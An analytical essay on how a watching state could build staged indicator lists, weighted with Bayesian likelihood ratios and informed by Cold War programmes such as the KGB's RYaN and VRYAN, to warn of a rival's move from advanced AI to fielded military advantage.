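# Staged indicator lists for warning of a rival's AI military breakout

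## What an AI military breakout would be and what warning is for

An AI military breakout is a rival's rapid move from advanced AI to a fielded military advantage that others cannot quickly offset. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means a rapid move from civilian enrichment to a bomb. "Fielded" means that trained units have the new capability and could use it. "Cannot quickly offset" means that the other side has no copy, countermeasure or existing deterrent that would blunt the advantage in time. No such breakout is publicly known. Writers on the subject mostly treat the United States as the watching state and China as the rival, though a Chinese analyst could apply the same reasoning to American laboratories.

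A country can lead in AI models without having achieved a breakout. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already here. CNAS argues that the state that built AGI would still have to turn it into power, which could sometimes prove unworkable. The system would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. So a country slightly behind in models could break out first if its engineers, factories and armed forces made better use of what they had.

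A breakout differs from ordinary military modernisation in its pace and in how hard the result is to counter, a difference of degree that requires judgment. In China, ordinary modernisation already includes a good deal of AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Chinese doctrine of overlapping phases: mechanization, then "informatization" (information technology for command, precision strike, space and cyber operations), then "intelligentization" (the use of AI and other advanced technologies for defence). Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentization in 2017, so analysts should expect to see a new Chinese drone with AI on board in a normal year. According to an older CNAS study, as reported by the South China Morning Post, most military changes from AI would be incremental and narrow at first, with some revolutionary ones later, and breakthroughs made in secret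 could bring strategic surprise.

A breakout also differs from an imminent attack. Cynthia Grabo, the American analyst whose Cold War handbook shaped the field, defined strategic warning as an assessment that the enemy has decided, or probably has decided, to use force (Proctor 2024, *The Warning Renaissance*). A rival can complete a breakout without making that decision. It may want the new force for coercion, deterrence or a war it has not yet thought of, so an analyst who waits for troops to deploy will miss the years in which the military balance changes.

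### Wonder weapons, systemic shifts and two routes

Mitre (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, gives the most useful account of how AI could produce such an advantage. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI might lead to the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon". The example was a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that a first strike would leave the victim unable to strike back in kind. Mitre distinguished this from a "systemic shift", in which many armed forces adopt AI at scale and the terms of military competition change, including whether forces can still hide from sensors, whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise decisions or delegate them. In a systemic shift, Mitre noted, history suggests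 that adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first.

These two kinds of breakout leave very different physical traces. The cyber weapon is code that runs on computers the rival already owns, and it can go from laboratory to operator without a factory. A shift from precision to mass needs airframes, motors, explosives and people who know how to use them. A breakout can therefore take a hardware route, which needs new weapons in quantity, or a software route, which delivers the advantage through networks or by updating existing weapons, with little or no new production.

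The routes do not match Mitre's categories exactly. Better command software installed in existing headquarters could cause a systemic shift with almost no production, while a wonder weapon could be a physical device that has to be manufactured and deployed at sea, such as a new sensor for finding submarines. The route matters more than the category for warning, because satellites can photograph a factory but not a software update.

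James Fearon is the main sceptic about the wonder weapon among the contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The task is too complex, the attacker can never test the whole plan in the real world, and the defender can use decoys, randomise, disconnect systems from networks or switch to other means of delivery. This seems right about nuclear forces, but Mitre's example concerned retaliation in cyberspace, and a rival could gain a great deal without being able to disarm a nuclear power. Karl Mueller adds, in the same collection, that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack first if they fear that a rival is about to acquire a disarming capability, even if that capability is a fantasy.

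The evidence on the software route has also changed. In mid-2025 Mitre thought that no wonder weapon yet existed, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk. In spring 2026 two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen on long hacking tasks, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI ran those tests on practice networks called cyber ranges. Success on a practice network is still far from breaking into a state's defended military systems, but models are closer to that than they were in mid-2025.

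### What warning does

Warning intelligence exists to give decision-makers time to act before a threat arrives. Proctor, an analyst on the American Joint Staff who reviewed the literature and consulted practitioners, describes a model from the Pentagon's warning network. In this model, leaders have many options while a threat is distant but cannot tell what they are facing. As the threat approaches, they understand it better but have fewer options, so a warning delayed until the threat is certain leaves them little they can do.

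Forecasting and warning have different aims. A forecaster who puts the chance of a Chinese breakout by 2030 at, say, 5 per cent has answered the question. A warning analyst given the same figure would keep watching, because being surprised could do so much harm. Practitioners describe this as attending to what is possible over what is most probable. Probability matters again later, when a government has to decide whether a particular response is justified. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who wrote one of the two leading works on warning, put the horizon for strategic warning at between six months and two years, while foresight studies look much further ahead.

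Routine assessment differs from warning mainly in what the analyst is looking for. Current intelligence covers recent events, and estimates usually set out the most likely course. An annual survey of Chinese forces could be accurate even if nobody on the team had considered a bulk order for drone motors together with a change in how a military laboratory does its research. A task force for the Director of Central Intelligence concluded in 1992 that warning analysts find threatening developments because they look for them, and other analysts mostly do not. Proctor proposes separating "exploratory" warning, which scans for new threats, from "transition" warning, which tracks a known threat closely so that leaders can put prepared plans into effect. Watching for an AI military breakout is transition warning, because the threat is already known.

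A warning also has to reach someone and affect a decision, even if that decision is to do nothing. Proctor repeats a complaint attributed to Henry Kissinger, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Timing makes persuasion harder. Reginald Jones, the British wartime scientist, said that intelligence must "bark at the right time". A warning given too early may turn out to be a false alarm, meaning that no breakout is under way. A missed warning is one that never comes or comes too late to use. Mueller's point about belief makes false alarms dangerous here, because a false alarm about a rival's AI could itself set off a preventive attack, or a campaign of sabotage against laboratories that were doing nothing unusual. Some intelligence writers hold that leaders forgive false alarms more easily than misses, which may be true where careers are concerned but is poor guidance for this kind of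 warning.

### Capability and intention

Intelligence analysts traditionally treat a threat as a capability combined with a hostile intention. Capability is what the rival's models, laboratories, factories and units can do. Intention covers two choices, whether to pursue a breakout and whether to use the resulting force. A government could easily decide to pursue a breakout without deciding to use the force.

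Grabo thought that warning had failed more often through poor political understanding than through lack of military evidence. Yet Grabo, the strategist Michael Handel and others advised governments to plan around capabilities. One reason, which the 1992 task force gave, is that foreign leaders often have not yet made a decision for spies to discover.

Chinese AI policy illustrates the trouble. CNAS used four interpretive lenses to assess whether China is pursuing AGI and found a "messy and still-developing mix": AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) draws the firmer conclusion that Xi's earlier remarks on AI as a strategic lever for "leapfrog development" presupposed AGI ambitions, even though he did not use the term. More speeches are unlikely to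 settle this kind of disagreement. Neither reading would establish that China intends a military breakout, which is a narrower aim than building AGI.

So a watching state should give most weight to capability, but AI capability can be very hard to observe. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal has argued that cyberspace upsets the old approach because the issue of capabilities "has basically disappeared" there. Sarah Kreps makes a similar point about AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues: it lacks visible indicators such as missile counts, and the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Kreps thinks outsiders can still observe some things, including published test results, the scale of computing and energy use, but these are signs of AI development in general and reveal little about weapons. Capability becomes visible again on the hardware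 route once factories and units are involved, but on the software route it may never do so, and analysts will have to rely on evidence of intention, however weak.

### Why the question is live in late 2026

For several years the United States could treat its lead in models as a margin of safety. The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. More recent figures are smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best models whose weights anyone can download and counted the days since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leader among them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI and Raschka use different indexes, so their figures should not be combined into one series, but three months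 is half the shortest horizon that Gentry and Gordon allow for strategic warning.

A model can evidently be close to the frontier in general ability but far behind it in hacking, which matters to an armed force and is the skill closest to the software route. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a British and American government assessment of cyberattack ability in July 2026 gave it 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. By December AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI judged that the gap on hacking tasks was still roughly the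 four to seven months it had estimated in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The trend could reverse. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs) could leave Chinese laboratories up to nine months behind. All these figures also cover only public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a state planning a breakout would have a strong reason to keep its best model private.

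### From a model to a fielded force

A watching state therefore needs signs from well beyond the public rankings. An indicator is an event or activity, named in advance, that the state would expect to see if its rival were moving toward a breakout. Indicators can come from any of five stages, which the example of a hypothetical drone force illustrates.

1. Frontier model capability: the rival has a model good enough for advanced engineering and research. A Chinese laboratory, say, trains one that writes flight-control software as well as the country's best engineers.
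2. Automated research: copies of the model do much of the research themselves. They work day and night on how drones can navigate and coordinate while an enemy jams their radio links.
3. Conversion into weapon designs: engineers turn the findings into designs that work outside a simulation. A design bureau builds a handful of prototypes, flies them at a test range, crashes most of them and tries again.
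4. Factory retooling: plants change over to make the weapon in quantity. A car-parts manufacturer clears its floor for new assembly lines and orders motors, batteries and cameras in bulk.
5. Training and deployment: units receive the weapon, learn to fight with it and move it to where it would count. Brigades practise mass launches, and containers of drones begin to arrive at coastal bases.

The stages can overlap, since a confident rival may order machine tools before the design is final. On the software route, the fourth stage almost disappears, and the fifth may involve little more than installing an update and briefing the operators.

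No government or research institute appears to have published a staged list of this kind, although classified ones may exist. CNAS comes closest. It urges Washington to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, and it sets out four phases of competition, but those phases depend on which country has AGI and do not cover design bureaus or factories. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises in which each scenario also serves as a signpost toward a transformed future. Mitre has urged the government to plan for a technological surprise in which China gets ahead, and others have proposed closer intelligence collection on Chinese AI. The think tank SCSP (2025) treats AI as a tool for predicting conflict, which is nearly the reverse problem. The five-stage list used here therefore takes its method from Cold War attack warning and its contents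 from AI measurement and the history of weapons production.

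## How an indicator list is built and how indicators combine

American intelligence agencies began writing indicator lists in about 1948, when they listed what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. Cynthia Grabo's classified handbook of the early 1970s explains how to write such a list, and *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) is its shortened public version. Her examples are invasions and missile crises, but most of the method also applies to a slower threat such as an AI military breakout.

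An indication is an actual report that an indicator on the list has occurred. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), thought "indication" was a good word because it suggests a symptom rather than a certainty.

### Grabo's method

The analyst starts by listing what the rival would have to do. Any state that goes to war must supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and issue the order to attack. On the hardware route, a rival fielding 100,000 new drones also needs motors, batteries, explosives and operators who have practised, so each goes on the list. The software route has fewer requirements: computing power, a way into the target's networks and people who can tell whether the tool works.

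A list of only the steps that are necessary would fit any country. To tailor it to one rival, the analyst adds what is known of that rival's doctrine and organisation, such as who approves a new weapon or which units receive new equipment first. Grabo thought that most refinements came from this kind of knowledge. A record of what the rival did last time is more useful but rarer. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, analysts refined a number of items on their Warsaw Pact lists. Analysts learn less from a crisis that fades away, because some of the activity may never have been preparation for war. Cases also become less useful with age, and Grabo warned against treating China's entry into the Korean War as an absolute guide to what China would do later.

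An AI military breakout has no precedent, so analysts have to base their indicators on related cases, such as how the rival brought its recent missiles or drones into production. They should treat these indicators as more tentative than Grabo treated hers.

Next the analyst breaks broad headings into events that someone could observe. On the Cold War lists, for example, "mobilization of manpower" became a dozen or more items. Grabo found that collectors in the field rarely opened the full list. They needed to know exactly what to look for in their own area, and where. Someone watching one industrial city in Guangdong would therefore find five items about that city more useful than a list of 300 about China.

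The list then needs regular revision, since each crisis brings developments that nobody had listed. Grabo expected even a great national mobilisation to involve only a small fraction of the items on a comprehensive list, and the best collectors to detect a smaller fraction still, so an analyst who waits for most of the items to appear will wait too long. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops, with missile regiments and tanks, to Cuba without a rumour of the movement leaving the country. Western analysts noticed only because the force had to travel by ship. Grabo also kept items on the list that nobody expected to detect, because a collector might get lucky.

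One of her conclusions poses a problem for a staged list. Early lists sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but the agencies later dropped the practice because it misled people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had moved to the border on 7–8 May and waited there for three months. In Hungary in 1956, the same army made all its preparations in a few days. The five stages of a breakout describe kinds of work, not the time left before an attack, which answers part of the objection. The rest depends on how firmly one stage has to follow another, which the next section discusses.

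Grabo suspected that an indicator list was most useful for the work of writing it, which forced analysts to think through the rival's steps one at a time. She did not believe that ticking off items had ever produced a warning. She preferred a chronology, which recorded every odd event by the date it happened rather than the date someone reported it. Preparations that had looked unrelated often turned out to have begun in the same week.

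### Three tests of an indicator

An indicator must be something a collector could observe. "China's leaders decide to seek a breakout" is the most important event on any list, but it is nearly useless as an indicator because the decision would be made in private. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), training slides from an American firm that teaches intelligence analysts, says an indicator should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique, and warns against words such as "nervous" or "abnormal" unless the analyst defines them. One slide turns a vague idea, the presence of insurgents in a country, into a scale. At the low end, fighters cross the border only for raids and have no safe havens. Near the top, most of them stay in the country all the time and have a headquarters there. With the levels defined this way, two analysts reading the same reports should choose the same one.

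The indicator also has to distinguish between the hypotheses, and most candidates fail this test. A record purchase of AI chips is very likely if a breakout is under way, but it is also very likely if Chinese companies want to sell chatbots or are stocking up because they expect tighter export controls. Pherson Associates has analysts write rival scenarios across the top of a grid and indicators down the side, then rate how likely each indicator is under each scenario, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". Analysts drop the indicators that are unlikely under few or none of the scenarios.

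The grid works only if it includes the innocent explanations. In 1984 American analysts had to explain why Soviet officials were talking and acting as if they feared a nuclear attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence for the White House, criticised them for settling on one strong interpretation and explaining away the facts that did not fit. It listed three explanations they might have compared: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear. The grid for a suspected breakout would need to include at least ordinary modernisation, commercial competition, a defensive reaction to the watching state's own programme, and bluff.

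Grabo gave most weight to preparations that were expensive and disruptive, such as calling up half a million reservists or starting a crash programme to build combat aircraft, because a government that is only bluffing has easier ways to frighten someone. She added that such measures may still be defensive. By this reasoning, a car plant giving up profitable civilian work to make airframes deserves much more weight than a speech about winning the AI race.

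Finally, the indication has to come in time. A sign that appears only as the drones reach their launch sites may be reliable but too late to be useful. Warning can also be delayed because analysts are slow to accept kinds of evidence they have not seen before. Grabo recalled that they took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. Once they had accepted that whole regiments were coming, they rarely took more than two months to accept that another had arrived. Nearly every sign of an AI military breakout would be new to analysts, which is a good reason to agree beforehand on what will count as evidence.

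A list also needs signs that a breakout is not happening. If every item is alarming, almost no report can lower the estimated probability of a breakout. Reassuring signs might include the rival's best laboratory continuing to publish its methods in detail, or a suspect motor factory continuing to fill civilian orders at the usual rate. Each would be less likely during a breakout than in normal times. Both deserve modest weight because a rival could fake them, but publishing methods would help its competitors, and motors sold to farmers could not go into weapons.

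### Rewriting a vague indicator

A first draft of an indicator list could easily include the item "The rival diverts AI computing to military research." Analysts could argue about every part of it. Chinese military institutes already use AI, so the item is arguably true today and would be true in any year.

A testable version might read, "Within any 90-day period, at least two of six named computing centres stop taking outside customers, while their electricity use stays within 10 per cent of the previous year's average; and a contract, tender or reliable human source connects at least one of them to a weapons design institute." The numbers are illustrative, and an analyst would have to set them from the centres' normal behaviour.

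Collectors now know to check customer bookings, power use and procurement records. The electricity condition excludes a centre that has shut for repairs. An analyst can also count how often the first two conditions occurred over the past three years when, as far as anyone knows, no breakout was under way. That count may well be high, because a company that reserves a centre to train its next commercial model would meet both. Only the connection to a design institute helps much to distinguish between the hypotheses, and it is the hardest part to observe.

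The record should distinguish "checked and absent" from "not checked", since an empty box can look reassuring when nobody was watching. The wording will also become outdated. Pherson Associates reminds analysts that targets learn the indicators and adapt, and a rival that learned of this indicator could keep a few token customers at each centre.

### How much a sign should change the estimate

The test of separation can be put in numbers. The likelihood ratio of a sign is how many times more probable the sign is if a breakout is under way than if it is not:

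likelihood ratio = (probability of the sign if there is a breakout) ÷ (probability of the sign if there is none)

A ratio of 4 means that the sign is four times as probable during a breakout. A ratio of 1 means that it carries no information, however sinister it looks, and a ratio below 1 counts against a breakout. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form if the analyst works in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

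odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst's starting probability of a breakout, or prior, is 5 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 19. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. A second, independent sign with the same ratio raises them to 16 to 19, or about 46 per cent.

The same calculation is easier to follow as a count. This example assumes that 50 of 1,000 situations that look alike at the start are breakouts, and that each sign appears in 80 per cent of the breakouts and 20 per cent of the rest. These figures are also illustrative.

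| What the analyst has seen | Breakouts remaining | Other cases remaining | Probability of a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One sign | 40 | 190 | about 17% |
| Two independent signs | 32 | 38 | about 46% |
| One sign, and a second that merely repeats it | 40 | 190 | about 17% |

The last row matters most in practice. If the second report only repeats the first, it rules out no innocent cases, and the probability stays at about 17 per cent. An analyst who mistook the repeat for new evidence would put the probability close to 50 per cent.

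The same information often reaches analysts more than once. Grabo described crises in which many situation reports repeated raw data that analysts had received 48 hours earlier. She advised filing each item under its original source and the date of the event, partly to avoid counting it twice. Two newspapers that quote the same leaked memo count as one sign, as do two satellite photographs of the same new factory roof.

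Dependence can also be harder to spot. Two signs are independent if, once the analyst knows whether a breakout is under way, seeing one does not change the probability of seeing the other. Separate events can fail this condition if they share an innocent cause. New export controls, for example, could lead Chinese laboratories both to hoard chips and to stop publishing. Each event might look suspicious alone, but once the first has appeared, the second is likely to follow even if there is no breakout. The analyst then needs the likelihood ratio for the second sign given the first. If that were 2 instead of 4, the two signs together would raise the illustrative 5 per cent probability of a breakout to about 30 per cent, not 46.

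This is a reason to collect signs from different kinds of activity. A laboratory that goes quiet, an unusual order for explosives and a change in brigade training share few innocent causes. Grabo reached much the same view without the arithmetic. She thought that larger ventures would produce anomalies across a wider range of activities, and she wanted analysts to keep fragments that seemed unrelated.

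Failing to see a sign is also evidence, and its strength depends on how reliably collectors would detect the sign. In the illustrative case, a sign that appears in 80 per cent of breakouts and 20 per cent of other cases is absent from 10 of the 50 breakouts and 760 of the 950 other cases. If collectors always detect the sign when it occurs, not seeing it lowers the probability of a breakout from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. If they detect it only half the time, not seeing it lowers the probability to about 3.4 per cent. If nobody can observe the place where the sign would appear, not seeing it should barely change the estimate.

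Nobody knows the true ratios. The top half of each one, how often a sign appears during a breakout, is a judgment because there are no past breakouts to count. There is better evidence for the bottom half, since every ordinary year shows how often the sign appears when nothing is happening. Grabo mentioned Bayes' theorem but did not think analysts needed a mathematical method. She thought it was enough to take each item in turn and ask whether it pointed to war, to peace, to something in between or to nothing. She was probably right about precision, and a ratio of 4 should not be treated as a measurement. But her method cannot show how far two weak signs together should move an estimate, or how little a repeated sign should move it. Rough ratios can, and they also let analysts compare the stages of a breakout, as a later section does.

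### RYaN, a list without weights

The best-documented large indicator programme was the Soviet Union's RYaN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack" and meant to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study published by the CIA, reports that the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, announced the programme to a closed meeting of officers in May 1981. KGB stations in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and parts of the Third World received their first instructions that November. The West was not preparing a first strike, so RYaN shows what happens when an intelligence service uses an indicator list to test a false hypothesis.

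Markus Wolf, who ran foreign intelligence for the Stasi, the East German security ministry, wrote up an August 1984 visit by KGB specialists in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). According to the note, the KGB had earmarked 300 posts for RYaN and reserved 50 of them for a new division to run the programme. That division was to include a watch unit of about 15 posts, with two people on duty around the clock.

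By then the KGB had a long list of indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces the Stasi's copy, which contains 292 indicators in five categories: political, military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some concern activity around particular buildings in Washington, and even in the White House parking lot. The KGB followed Grabo's advice closely by making its indicators specific enough to observe.

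In its *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), the Stasi stated that it covered 226 of the 292 indicators, or 77 per cent, "though to varying degree". That percentage counts every indicator equally, so it doesn't reflect how important the gaps were. The Stasi called for more effort on the American political and military leadership, and admitted that it had no reliable way to monitor America's strategic nuclear forces, which would carry out the strike. It also noted that it had yet to determine which were the "key indicators", five years after RYaN began.

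Many items did little to distinguish preparations for an attack from ordinary life. In 1986 the Stasi proposed adding "limitations or increase" of transit travel between West Germany and West Berlin, and either an interruption or a significant increase in visits to East Berlin by Western soldiers. A sharp change in either direction can be a sign if the analyst knows what is normal, and the report did insist on continuous monitoring of the normal situation. But the Stasi also proposed treating it as an indicator if Western intelligence services kept to their usual routine when other changes suggested they would be more active. With that item on the list, both increased activity and calm could count as preparation for war, and hardly any observation could count as evidence against it.

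Other items reflected Soviet habits more than American ones. Fischer's commentary in *Forecasting Nuclear War* cites stockpiling mineral oil and slaughtering cattle in large numbers, which the Warsaw Pact might have done before a war. He suspects that the KGB was reusing lessons from Hitler's surprise invasion of 1941. The KGB misapplied Grabo's first step by asking what its own side would have to do, even though a third of the nuclear forces it was watching stood permanently ready to fire.

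Lev Shapkin, the KGB general who led the 1984 visit, told the East Germans that the United States could decide to strike without taking every measure on the list, because so many of its weapons were always on alert. Wolf recorded Shapkin's advice to include only indicators that were indispensable to an attack, to keep revising them, and to make sure analysts were not misled by the sheer number of them. The advice was sound, but the catalogue that followed in November still had 292 entries.

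Fischer found no sign that either service had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or set a point at which their accumulation would predict an attack. A count of indicators means very little unless analysts know how often each one appears in ordinary times. If each of the 226 covered indicators had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a quiet month (an illustrative figure), officers would report an average of about 11 indications a month even if nobody was planning an attack.

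### VRYAN, weights without a hypothesis

The KGB did use weights in VRYAN, a computer model that went into service in 1979. The name adds the Russian word for "surprise" to the abbreviation RYAN. The model worked differently from the reports sent by KGB stations, though some writers use the two names interchangeably. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a database of 40,000 weighted elements and a staff of about 200 to supply it with data. The elements reportedly came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War.

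The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its operators believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but preferred a score of 70 to leave a margin. They treated 40 as the critical level, below which the KGB and the military leadership would tell the politicians that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Reports are said to have gone once a month to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. The board could not establish how much the reports influenced the Politburo, and found no evidence of military plans tied to the score.

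KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively stronger, so this number measured how tempting a strike might be. It was not a probability of attack, and it did not show whether anyone was preparing one. The Soviet economy would have fallen behind whether or not Washington had such a plan, so the decline had a likelihood ratio of about 1. At most, it justified starting with a somewhat higher prior.

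The weakness that worried the Soviet leaders was real. The board cited American simulations in which Soviet strategic forces, after a surprise attack, could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war aims required. VRYAN may well have measured Soviet vulnerability correctly, but that vulnerability was not evidence of what the United States intended. A state watching a rival could make the same mistake if it scored the rival's lead in AI models and treated the score as the probability of a breakout.

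### A self-feeding circle, or a reasonable list badly used

Most of RYaN's reputation comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. By his account, officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. In what he called a vicious circle, headquarters was then "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more".

Such a rule does so much damage because it pushes the likelihood ratio of each report towards 1. An officer who leaves out signs he thinks are harmless helps distinguish peacetime from preparations for an attack. Once he has to send them anyway, a report becomes about as probable in peacetime as before an attack. The reports were also not independent. Stations in several capitals were answering the same questions from Moscow, so their agreement partly reflected the questions, and each round of alarm in Moscow produced more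 questions.

Unredacted (2014), a blog about declassified documents, read the Stasi papers as implying that RYaN increased the danger of nuclear war. It based this partly on the phrase "clear-headedness about the entire RYaN complex", which it took as a hint that the KGB and the Stasi were worried. In Wolf's note, the phrase describes what the new division's staff would need from their training, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

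Earlier writers on RYaN had only the shortened list that Gordievsky published, with its instructions to check blood banks and watch the heads of churches. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, argues that the full list makes the programme look more rational and effective than earlier accounts did. For instance, RYaN's watchers had found and followed two presidential aircraft equipped for nuclear war, from which the president and an emergency cabinet would have commanded. The aircraft were a good indicator because they were specific, observable and closely connected to nuclear war.

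Jones also points out that several items in the catalogue would have occurred during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The wider manoeuvres included radio-silent flights that brought 16,000 American troops to Europe. Staff in the exercise put on protective gear and practised a new format for nuclear orders. These signs are worth watching, but they look much the same in a realistic rehearsal as in the first hours of a war. Gordievsky said that Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram that week about a non-existent alert at American bases. No copy of the telegram has been found, and no RYaN report from that month is available.

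The two views can largely be reconciled, because Jones mostly describes what was on the list, while Gordievsky describes what happened to the reports. A fairly rational list could still feed a cycle of alarm if officers had to pass on signs they did not believe and the list included almost nothing reassuring. Not every report was alarming. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, remembered RYaN as "window dressing", a stream of regular reports that no country meant to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. But those reports did not lead anyone to close the programme. In September 1987 the KGB's monthly summary of indicators for a sudden nuclear attack covered NATO's elimination of intermediate and tactical nuclear missiles, and the summaries continued until at least April 1989.

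## Why arrange indicators by stage, and how much time each stage leaves

The KGB sorted its 292 indicators by subject, so an officer who saw several of them could not tell how far the supposed preparations had gone. Sorting by stage puts each indication in a sequence and gives a rough idea of how much time is left. If analysts learn that a Chinese bureau is flying prototypes of a new drone, they can reasonably expect that the factory work and training are still to come.

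This reasoning assumes that every stage is necessary, that the stages come in order, and that each leaves traces an outsider could find. American agencies gave up time-ordered lists for attack warning because an army could get ready in days or wait at a border for months. Developing a weapon is more orderly, since nobody can mass-produce a drone before someone has designed it. But weapons programmes still skip, overlap and repeat stages, and the traces are often faint.

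### What a watcher can see of weapons development

In December 1939, Reginald Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for Britain's Air Staff in the Second World War, wrote down the stages in developing a new weapon. *People, ideas, machines VII*, Cummings's notes on Jones's memoir, quotes them. General academic or commercial research comes first. Then someone who knows what the armed forces need thinks of a use for the results. A service laboratory does its own research and runs small trials, the service holds large trials, and finally it adopts the weapon.

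Jones thought the general research was usually public, which is why several countries often had the same idea at about the same time. The laboratory work and the large trials were harder to observe, but he considered them the most important stages for timely warning. He saw no way to learn about the laboratory work except through spying and researchers' indiscretions, though he added that a laboratory's recruitment of eminent scientists might give away its subject. He did not make production a separate stage, but later in the war his section used its knowledge of the German flying bomb to work out where the factories were likely to be, which led it to the Volkswagen works at Fallersleben.

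David Brandwein described much the same pattern in the Soviet Union in *Interaction in Weapons R&D*, an article based on a 1966 talk and published in the CIA's in-house journal. Analysts could follow basic research in scientific journals, but they could detect only trends because the same research might serve many weapons. Once the Soviet Union decided to build a particular weapon, preliminary design, laboratory tests and prototypes all happened out of sight. Long-range missiles and space systems became visible again at their flight tests, three to five years after design had begun. Brandwein thought the Soviet Union could test anti-missile systems for years without American analysts knowing.

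A move into secrecy can itself be a sign. Some people advocated looking for subjects that suddenly disappeared from the journals. Brandwein was cautious about this, because it is hard to prove that work has stopped, and analysts still would not know what had replaced it. Alexander (1982) reports in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a RAND study, that Soviet scientists who did secret military work had trouble publishing it and could hardly ever travel abroad. So a named specialist who stops both publishing and attending foreign conferences is better evidence than a year in which a journal prints few papers on a subject, although a promotion into management could explain both changes.

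### How long the watcher takes

The watching state also loses time after it has seen something, because it must collect the evidence, analyse it, agree on what it means and pass it to someone who can act. Brandwein's two case histories suggest that this response lag can last longer than the rival's secret work.

American and Soviet engineers both began work on guidance for intercontinental missiles in about 1955. The Americans used a simple engine with fixed thrust and a complex guidance system, whose onboard computer kept calculating where the engine should cut out. The Soviet missile followed a path calculated in advance, with a more elaborate engine and almost no onboard computing. American intelligence began to collect useful flight-test data on the Soviet system in 1959, but its analysts did not understand the system until 1963. Their findings began to reach people outside the intelligence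 agencies in 1965, long after American designers had finished. That was about ten years after the Soviet work began and six years after the useful data began to arrive.

Even then the details did not always reach the right people. One analyst had noticed that Soviet missiles stayed stable without the fragile, expensive instruments used in American ones. He got the idea into a proposal for a NASA launch vehicle. NASA rejected the idea because nobody had enough experience testing it, unaware that the Soviet Union had been doing so for years.

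Nobody urgently needed that information, so the guidance case may overstate the lag to expect in a crisis. In Brandwein's other case, American planners needed to know the frequencies of Soviet anti-missile radars to get their warheads past the defences. In 1960 a U-2 spy plane photographed a very large radar, which the Americans nicknamed Hen House, near the Sary Shagan test range. The photograph could not show the radar's frequency, so analysts had to estimate it. Most settled on about 1,000 megahertz, close to what American engineers were using for the same job, and the agencies designing ways past the radar received that figure.

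In 1962 the Soviet Union exploded nuclear warheads high above the range. The electrically charged cloud reflected radar signals to American receivers, some at a much lower frequency. For a long time most analysts showed little interest, because they were convinced that a nuclear explosion would blind a long-range radar working at such a frequency. They based this belief on American tests in the tropics, but the Soviet Union was likely to put these radars in the Arctic, where the effect is much weaker. By late 1964 most of the groups working on the problem had the right answer, though one still disagreed. The correction took another two years to reach the laboratories in a useful form, six years after the photographs and four after the signals.

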